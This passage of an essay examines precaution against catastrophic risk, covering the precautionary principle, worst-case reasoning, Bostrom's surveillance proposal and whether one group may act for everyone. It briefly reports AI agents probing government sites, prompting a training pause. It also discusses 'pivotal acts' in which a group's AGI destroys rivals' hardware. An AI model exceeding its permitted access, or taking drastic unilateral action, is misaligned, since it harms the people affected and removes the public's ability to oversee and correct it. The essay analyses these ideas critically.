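This reading is hard to reconcile with Jonas's memoirs, which Ferguson quotes. In them, Jonas repeated that survival would require limits on freedom and acknowledged that Popper had publicly accused him of supporting dictatorship. The record of dictatorships is another reason for doubt. During the Great Leap Forward, Chinese officials hid the kind of bad news that Jonas wanted rulers to act on. Under Weber's ethic of responsibility, anyone who hands power to a tyrant for the sake of the future must answer for that foreseeable result.

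### The precautionary principle

Dinneen says scholars generally credit Jonas with the theory behind the precautionary principle, though Jonas never used the term. The principle is a family of rules that call for protection against serious harm before there is proof of it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives a much-quoted version from the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a 1992 United Nations conference. Under this version, "lack of full scientific certainty" does not justify delaying cost-effective steps to protect the environment when serious or irreversible damage threatens.

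That version of the precautionary principle removes only one excuse for delay, so a government can still refuse to act because a measure costs too much. Under stronger versions, uncertainty about a serious harm is itself a reason to take precautions, or anyone who proposes a risky activity must first show that it is safe.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong version of the precautionary principle, taken literally, forbids every option. A nuclear power station might melt down, so the principle forbids building it. Without the station, the country may burn more coal, which also kills people, so the principle forbids that too. Sunstein thinks people fail to notice this because they look only at the danger that worries them. The foundation faces the same problem, since its programme might backfire and unchecked warming might be catastrophic.

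The problem gets worse if a bare possibility of disaster is enough to justify precaution. Rendall borrows an example from the philosopher Neil Manson, in which cuts in greenhouse gas emissions cause a worldwide depression, militarists come to power, and a nuclear war follows. Nobody can rule this out, so defenders of precaution require a minimum level of plausibility, which Henry Shue calls the "anti-paranoia requirement", according to Hopster.

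Rendall considers a threat serious enough if we understand well how it could happen and have good reason to think that one option is more dangerous than the other. He thinks climate change and nuclear war qualify, but few other dangers do so far. He admits the line isn't sharp. Worrying that television broadcasts might attract hostile aliens perhaps sounds absurd only because people are used to television. Before the first atomic bomb test, the physicist Arthur Compton took seriously the chance that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, even at odds of about three in a million. In a world of 8 billion people, those odds would mean 24,000 expected deaths.

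### When to reason from the worst case

In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a more systematic way to fix the precautionary principle. He started from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin fails as a general rule because it would stop you from crossing the road to collect a prize. Gardiner followed John Rawls in restricting it to cases where decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and could face unacceptable outcomes if they chose another option. He added that the outcomes considered must be realistic.

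Applied to three decisions about catastrophic risk, the conditions give different advice:

| | Creating a pathogen that could kill everyone, for a modest scientific gain | Cutting emissions to prevent catastrophic warming | Running the cooling programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are there reliable probabilities? | No | No | No |
| Does one option guarantee a bearable result? | Yes, not creating it | Yes, if the cuts are affordable and sufficient | No, humanity might die out either way |
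| Would choosing it mean giving up much? | No | Not for people who are already comfortable | There is no such option |
| Advice | Hold back | Act | None |

Gardiner's rule works best when someone proposes to create a new danger for a small benefit. It also supports removing a danger when the sacrifice required is bearable. It can't help the foundation decide, because the worst outcome is the same whether or not the aircraft fly. Many attempts to reduce existential risk have this feature. Cutting the chance of extinction from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would be extremely valuable, but under maximin it is no better than leaving the risk unchanged, since extinction is possible either way.

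The staff might do better by being pessimistic about the probabilities. *‘We simply do not know’* distinguishes cases where nobody can assign any probability from cases where people can at least give a range. Suppose the staff think the programme has somewhere between a 5 and 30 per cent chance of backfiring, a 20 per cent chance of changing nothing, and otherwise succeeds. If the chance of backfire is 5 per cent, the programme lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.125 of a percentage point. If it is 30 per cent, the programme raises the risk by 0.05 of a point, so a pessimist would refuse the grant. But the staff are also unsure how dangerous the warming is, and pessimism about that could favour the programme.

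*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons to be pessimistic. One is that we can't give precise probabilities and should decide as if they were unfavourable. The other is that bad scenarios deserve extra attention even when we know how likely they are. Astronomers have a fair idea of how often large asteroids hit the Earth, so only the second reason supports giving that danger special weight.

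*There is no core to precaution* argues that no single rule or formula can capture what people mean by precaution, and looks instead at several practices used in navigation. A captain in fog may slow down, post a lookout and sound the horn, and it would be odd to ask which of these is the most cautious. The captain has options between full speed and staying in port. The foundation may also have options between flying all its aircraft and doing nothing.

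### What waiting is worth

One thing the staff could do is wait and learn more. Suppose that a plan is worth +100 if it works and −100 if it backfires, that it has a 60 per cent chance of working, and that nobody can undo it. Acting now is worth

(0.6 × 100) − (0.4 × 100) = 20.

If a study costing 10 would reveal the truth, the planners could go ahead only in the good case. Waiting for the study is worth

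(0.6 × 100) − 10 = 50.

Planners who compared acting now with never acting would go ahead, because 20 is more than 0, and would miss the much better option of waiting for the study. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value", and here it is 40 before subtracting the cost of the study. This benefit depends on the plan being irreversible, because planners who could cancel a failing plan immediately and without loss would have no reason to wait.

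Studies can also be wrong. If this one gives the right answer only 80 per cent of the time, whether the plan is good or bad, waiting is worth 30. At 70 per cent it is worth 20, no more than acting at once. The foundation's position could be worse, since a small trial of the cooling programme might run for decades before anyone could tell how it had affected rainfall.

Delay can do irreversible harm too. Add a 10 per cent chance that waiting costs 500, perhaps because the catastrophe comes first. The expected loss is 50, so waiting for the perfect study is now worth

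50 − (0.1 × 500) = 0,

and the planners should act immediately. The two choices are equally good when the chance of that loss is 6 per cent. The same rule, which is to choose the option with the highest expected value after allowing for what one might learn, recommends waiting in the first case and acting in the second.

A warning that we can't undo an action is incomplete if it leaves out whether we could undo the effects of delay. *Interpreting the Precautionary Principle* reserves precautionary action for when the threat of irreversible damage is palpable and the benefits of intervening are clear. Extreme warming might meet the first condition, but the benefits of the cooling programme aren't yet clear.

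### Who has to show that it is safe?

Precaution can also settle who has to produce the evidence. A laboratory that wants to create a dangerous pathogen knows more about its own safety measures than the neighbours do, and it gains from the research while they share the danger. If the neighbours had to prove that the pathogen would escape, the laboratory could carry on by not investigating the risk. Requiring the laboratory to show that its work is safe gives it a reason to investigate.

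No one can be expected to prove that an accident will never happen, so somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable and which reviewers to trust. In *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle*, Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar base the principle on what present-day societies wish to avoid, not on a moral truth that holds whatever people want. On that view, it seems natural for public institutions to set the standard and for the people exposed to the danger to have a say in it.

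The foundation would be creating a new danger for the farmers, so it owes them evidence about their rain before it flies anything. But it would be responding to a danger created by everyone who burns fossil fuels, hardly any of whom have had to show that their emissions are safe. A rule that puts the burden of proof only on newcomers favours the risks people already live with. A regulator could reject nuclear power stations, then dams, then wind farms, each for a respectable precautionary reason, and leave the country burning coal.

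## May one group act for everyone to prevent a catastrophe?

Suppose the foundation shows, as well as anyone could, that its cooling programme would make the world safer, but governments still can't agree whether to allow it. The staff might decide to go ahead anyway, because the catastrophe could happen before governments agree.

People sometimes accept that one group may act for others without asking them. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious stranger, and firefighters may pull down a house to stop a fire from spreading. In both cases there is no time to ask, hardly anyone would deny the danger, and only a few people bear the harm. The owner of the house can claim compensation afterward. The foundation's staff, by contrast, have years in which to ask, informed people disagree about the danger, and a serious mistake could kill everyone who would be owed compensation.

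A group could never get everyone's consent to its plan, and giving each person a veto would leave everyone facing the existing danger, which nobody agreed to either. A more promising standard is whether the plan makes each person safer. If it removes a 1 per cent risk of death and adds a 0.2 per cent risk, everyone is safer by the group's estimates. But someone who puts the original risk at 0.1 per cent will think the plan doubles his risk, and he has to bear it because the group made a different estimate.

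### Watching everyone

Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, considers how much power over everyone it might take to keep the world safe. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but there may be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. An atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to produce, but if anyone could have made one from glass, metal and a battery, people would have started destroying cities soon after the secret got out. Bostrom argues that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that the urn contains no black ball, though he doesn't claim that it contains one.

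Bostrom blames two gaps in governance. States can't reliably stop an individual from preparing something terrible in private, and no authority can reliably stop states from endangering each other. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city if it were easy, which would be over 8,000 people today. He imagines catching them with a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious activity, and officers check what it finds. This would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of the world's income. Some dangers would also require a global authority that could compel every state to take part. Bostrom likens a state that refused on privacy grounds to a failed state that shelters pirates.

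Finding 8,000 plotters among 8 billion people is very hard. A system that accused only one innocent person in a thousand would accuse 8 million innocent people. Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Even that standard requires a false alarm rate of one in 10,000 and would put 800,000 innocent people in prison.

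Bostrom grants that these powers could protect despots from rebellion and leave people with unpopular beliefs nowhere to hide. If a pernicious ideology captured a world government, there might also be no other country left to show a better way. He does not say whether the benefits outweigh these risks. A comment on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an online forum post replying to Bostrom, stresses that his claims about surveillance are conditional and that critics often misread them. On that reading, the strength of the argument for surveillance and global government is roughly proportional to the probability of the black ball.

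The objection is more serious for longtermists than for other people, because a permanent tyranny would itself be an existential catastrophe. Bostrom counts a disaster as "devastation" if it kills 15 per cent of humanity or more than halves the world's output for over a decade, and humanity could probably recover from either. Suppose that there is a 10 per cent chance of such a disaster this century, that one in ten such disasters would do permanent damage, and that surveillance would prevent them all. Surveillance would then reduce existential risk by one percentage point. If it also created a 2 per cent chance of permanent tyranny, a longtermist should reject it. Someone who counted only deaths among people now alive might still want it, since it would prevent at least 120 million deaths in expectation.

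Bostrom doubts that the world could wait until it sees a black ball before building the system. Construction would take years, whereas a blogger might explain how to misuse a laboratory's result only hours or days before somebody tries. He therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly switched off. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it is risky even if nobody intends to switch the system fully on. Its designers could reduce the danger by requiring several independent bodies to approve its use. He adds that a well-meant project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic.

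Bostrom's hypothesis is about what would make the world safe, and leaves open who would have the right to act. He says that, as far as the hypothesis goes, it would be satisfactory if one superpower became strong enough to impose protection on everyone else.

### Whose catastrophe is it?

Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that existing methods for studying existential risk aren't yet fit for purpose and may even increase harm. Among other things, they say researchers need to account for the dangers of exceptional actions taken to prevent a catastrophe. In the book chapter of the same name, Cremer and Kemp (2024) also object to the dominant approach's definition of existential risk as the loss of very large quantities of value. They say this definition depends on utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions that most people don't share, and that the approach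 suits elites who are helping to create the dangers.

The criticism matters a great deal when a group wants to act alone on everyone's behalf, even though a definition can be unpopular and still be right. People of almost any outlook want to avoid dying in a plague, so a group that prevents one can reasonably say that it served them. A group that overrules their governments to make sure humanity eventually settles the galaxy can't say this, because many of them would not regard a long future on Earth as a loss.

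One alternative is to work through institutions that people already accept. Barrett and Schmidt (2022), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, think the argument for longtermism is stronger for institutions than for individuals. The United States government alone budgeted about $6 trillion for 2022, far more than any philanthropist could spend, and a constitution can shape decisions for centuries. Some of the usual objections are also weaker when applied to institutions. A single donor may have only a minute chance of preventing a disaster, but a government has a much better chance, so its case for acting needn't rely on tiny probabilities. And although people resent a theory that tells parents not to favour their own children, they already expect legislators not to favour their own families.

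An institution also needs legitimacy, meaning the right to rule. Common theories hold that a government gets this right from the consent of the people it governs, from laws it can justify to all reasonable people, or from fair democratic procedures. Barrett and Schmidt admit that longtermism seems to conflict with all three, since citizens generally haven't agreed to longtermist policies or voted for them. The political theorist Ross Mittiga argues that in an emergency, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, a government may legitimately use powers that would be illegitimate in normal times, and that climate change may be such an emergency. Barrett and Schmidt answer that longtermists should be alarmed by a government that declares a perpetual emergency, because it could abuse its powers and lock in bad values. A pandemic usually ends within a few years, but existential risk may last for centuries,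 so a government that claimed emergency powers against it might never have to give them up.

Another way to resolve the conflict is to say that the living also rule over future people, who therefore deserve a say. Future people may vastly outnumber the living, in which case they would win any vote. But they can't vote, and whoever claimed to speak for them would in effect govern everyone else. Some places have appointed an ombudsman for future generations, which is much safer because an ombudsman can complain about laws but can't pass them.

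Barrett and Schmidt conclude that longtermists probably have more reason to support democracy than to bypass it. Authoritarian governments have poor environmental records, and the only systematic attempt they know of to measure how well governments pursue long-run goals found a strong correlation with democracy. This isn't very strong evidence about preventing extinction, though. Rich countries tend to be democracies, so wealth may explain part of the correlation, and neither kind of government has much of a record of preventing rare disasters.

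### Acting alone with advanced AI

Some AI researchers who doubt that institutions will act in time have discussed pivotal acts instead. A pivotal act is a single large action that removes a threat to humanity, usually imagined as taken by one group with advanced AI. Yudkowsky's usual example is a group having its AI burn all the GPUs, the chips used to train AI systems, so that nobody else can build a dangerous one. He says he chose it to be frank about how frightening such an act would be.

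The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2022), in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, sets out an argument that he had heard from dozens of people. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most of what people can:

1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it very carefully with human values.
2. If the first group to build a safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI that kills everyone.
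3. The first group should therefore use its AGI to destroy the other groups' hardware.

Critch accepts the premises, except that he would change the second to refer to what "the world" allows instead of what the group allows. He rejects the conclusion because the group needn't do everything itself. Before it has AGI, it will probably develop other surprising abilities, which it can demonstrate to influential outsiders who can help regulate the technology.

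He also thinks that intending to act alone does harm long before anyone acts. A laboratory that plans to disable its rivals must hire people willing to be hostile to the rest of the world. They will find it hard to cooperate with other institutions, and as the staff grows and changes, they will start to suspect each other. Their chief executive may wonder whether people who would attack other companies for the greater good might one day attack his. If the laboratory builds something powerful, its staff will feel pressure to use it before anyone can stop them. Employees who leave will take news of the plan elsewhere. Rival companies will then fear for their property and even their physical safety, and they will take more risks as they hurry to finish first.

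Critch thinks humanity should develop the ability to shut down a runaway AI, but that AI companies shouldn't be the ones planning to do so. Critch (2022), in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, calls the alternative a pivotal process. For example, several states and companies, each responsible for a different part, might make the internet far more secure and install devices that disable computers running rogue AI. He thinks this is safer and more practical than one laboratory trying to do it all, though he doesn't predict that it would succeed.

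In the comments on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, Yudkowsky said that the shared route sounded "obviously impossible in real life". He challenged Critch to first get governments to ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous. John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, had made the same comparison. Governments hadn't banned the research, even though everyone knows what a plague is and nobody stands to make a fortune from the work. Wentworth thought that aiming to act alone made success many times more likely, even after allowing for the fear it would cause. He later conceded that he had been somewhat too pessimistic, since governments had moved slightly closer to stopping dangerous AI work, but he still didn't expect a ban.

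Yudkowsky also thinks a shared process sounds less frightening only because nobody has described it in detail. He asked Critch what would happen to countries that refused to let anyone monitor their computers, and who would control the weapons. These are good questions, because a network that can disable hardware in any country would have much the same power as Bostrom's global authority, no matter how many governments helped install it.

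Pivotal acts also become more alarming when they are described in detail. One participant pointed out that if a group destroyed the world's GPUs, every government would treat it as an enemy and then rebuild the factories. To stop them from rebuilding, the group would have to defeat the world's armies, and then either govern the world itself or control whoever did. Each side can therefore show that the other's plan leads to something close to a world government.

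Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, distinguished between choices that are "safer" because they make the chooser less likely to cause harm and choices that are "safer" because they reduce harm overall. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, American regulators blocked tests for the virus. This made it less likely that a faulty test would hurt someone, but the lack of tests did much more harm. Similarly, a laboratory that refuses to attempt a pivotal act may be less likely to cause a disaster itself, but its refusal may make a disaster more likely overall. Critch would deny that refusing raises the overall risk. But someone who accepts the moral distinction between doing harm and allowing it could agree with Bensinger about the odds and still think that the laboratory should refuse.

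Bensinger also worries that people will stop discussing pivotal acts if they come to see anyone who does as a villain. If such an act then turned out to be necessary, a frightened team might attempt it at the last minute without having thought it through. Critch worries that this talk, including half-serious jokes about melting chip factories, frightens the people whose cooperation everyone needs. Both may be right, because talk of pivotal acts is much more alarming from the head of an AI company than from a philosopher.

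### How fast, and how many?

Bensinger thought that if anything saved the future, there was a 2 to 5 per cent chance it would be a shared process. Another participant gave about the same figure for planned pivotal acts. They disagreed partly about how AI would develop. The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy notes that critics of pivotal acts tend to assume slow progress with many competitors. She asks what a group should do if no international project existed and one project could suddenly get far ahead of everyone else.

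The table gives invented chances of avoiding a catastrophe in each situation.

| | Slow progress, many competitors | Sudden progress, one leader |
|---|---|---|
| The leading group plans to act alone | 20% | 10% |
| The leading group plans for a shared process | 50% | 1% |

Planning to act alone is ten times better if progress is sudden, but it is the better plan overall only if the chance of sudden progress is above 77 per cent. The group has to choose its plan, and hire people to carry it out, before it knows whether progress will be sudden or slow. If progress turns out to be slow, the fear and racing that Critch describes will have done harm with no benefit. Wentworth could accept this reasoning but dispute the 50 per cent figure.

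Kosoy sketches how a group might act alone and still behave decently. It would commit to ensuring that nobody could predictably regret supporting it or failing to oppose it. It would obey international law unless it absolutely had to break it to prevent a catastrophe on the scale of a nuclear war, and it would compensate any economy it disrupted. Critics asked how a group could know in advance that only it could prevent the catastrophe. Anyone convinced that the world is about to end can claim the exception. One critic observed that a full nuclear exchange would probably kill fewer than a billion people, so someone who thought a nuclear war would stop a deadly AI might even try to start one.

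A commenter on Critch's post suggested that AI developers sign a contract in advance. Once one of them had built AGI, the others would stop on request, and in return the winner would treat them well. This would replace force with agreement and remove much of the reason to fear an attack. But only the developers would have agreed, and everyone else would have to trust whoever won.

### "Better us than someone else"

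When Critch wrote, he was relieved that the leading AI companies didn't seem to favour pivotal acts. But people use a milder version of the same reasoning to start and defend such companies. They say that powerful AI is coming whatever they do, so careful people should build it before careless people do.

Many scientists on the Manhattan Project also reasoned this way. Bostrom recalls that they justified their work by the danger that Nazi Germany would get the atomic bomb first, but continued after Germany had lost. Most came to favour international control of nuclear energy, but by then they had little say over it. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years after the war. Spies helped, but Bostrom thinks without them it would have taken only another year or two. The scientists were wrong about how close Germany was to a bomb, although when they started they had no safe way to find out.

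A founder's decision depends on similar guesses. Suppose that a careless company will otherwise build AGI, with a 30 per cent chance of catastrophe. A careful company would have only a 10 per cent chance of causing one, and if it enters the race, it has a 40 per cent chance of finishing first. The overall risk is then

(0.4 × 10) + (0.6 × 30) = 22 per cent,

so entering seems to reduce the danger by 8 percentage points. But another competitor also gives everyone less time for testing. If this adds more than 8 points to the risk, the careful company has made things worse.

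Founders are also badly placed to judge how careful their companies will be. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 30 per cent, and four companies enter, each adding 3 percentage points to the risk by speeding up the race. Each founder believes his company is the careful one and expects it to reduce the risk to 25 per cent. If all four are as careless as the company they hoped to beat, together they raise it to 42 per cent.

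Defenders can reply that a new company hardly speeds up a race that is already intense. One participant made a similar point about pivotal acts, which he thought would add little to the other reasons for racing. If he is right, most of the 8 points remain. Nobody can test this by comparing the industry with and without a particular company, because its rivals would have hired its staff and spent its investors' money.

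Bensinger expects careful projects to be much slower than careless ones, and Bostrom warns that one cautious developer may achieve nothing if incautious ones rush in after it. A careful company that is losing the race therefore has to either become less careful or give up hope of finishing first.

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded with an emphasis on safety, faced this choice in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had ended its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. This follows naturally from the argument for entering the race, since a careful company that stops while others continue leaves the work to them. But that argument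 depends on a careful company behaving differently from its rivals, and the new policy removes one of the differences when the race is closest.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Defenders of Anthropic can argue that Altman would have ignored the same essay from someone who didn't run a leading company, while critics can argue that there might be less need to pace AI development if Anthropic had never joined the race. Amodei's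 proposals resemble Critch's pivotal process, but so far they are mostly promises, and it will take time to see whether the evaluators change any company's decisions.

OpenAI has gone beyond promises by pausing some of its training. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) reported that the company would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. A leading company can evidently stop training for a while without waiting for a treaty. But OpenAI chose when to stop and, according to this report, would also judge when it was safe to start again.

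### What a group would have to show

Firefighters can pull down a house without asking the owner, but the town set up the brigade before the fire, decided what it could do, and can dismiss its chief. Similarly, Critch says that an institution could have the job of shutting down runaway technology, as long as it isn't an AI company. People can consent in advance to powers that they would have no time to discuss in an emergency. The consent won't be unanimous, but those who lose the vote can campaign to change the rules.

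One group may act for everyone only if its powers are reversible in practice. An unused surveillance system is easy to switch off, but Bostrom quotes a warning that it would be difficult to dismantle and dangerous in the wrong hands. It would be safer for the powers to lapse after a few years unless legislators renewed them. Bostrom also lists narrower measures, such as background checks for workers in some laboratories, and having a few closely monitored companies make synthetic DNA so that customers needn't own the machines. A government could repeal these if they did more harm than good, but he points out that they would protect people from far fewer dangers than the surveillance system would.

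Outside checks matter most when a group's main reason for acting is its own estimates, because the unilateralist's curse makes those estimates likely to be too optimistic. The group needs to hear from people who have seen the same evidence and gain nothing from the plan. Their input helps more if they can do more than advise, since a company will find it harder to ignore an evaluator who can publish findings or halt the work.

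The group should also say in advance what would make it stop. In 1942, when the promise would have been easy to make, the Manhattan Project scientists could have agreed to leave if Germany was no longer a threat. Some would probably have broken the promise, but the others could have held them to it. A company that fears losing to careless rivals could promise to stop if they do too, and let inspectors check. This is a smaller commitment than promising to stop alone, but it could still fail if one capable rival refused.

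Yudkowsky could object that a laboratory with a day to prevent extinction has no time for any of this. That is true, and many people would want the laboratory to act if it were right about the danger. But everyone else would have only the laboratory's word that it was right. The foundation has more time, so its staff can submit their figures to outside scientists, ask governments to create a body that could authorise the flights, and give the farmers a hearing before any aircraft takes off.
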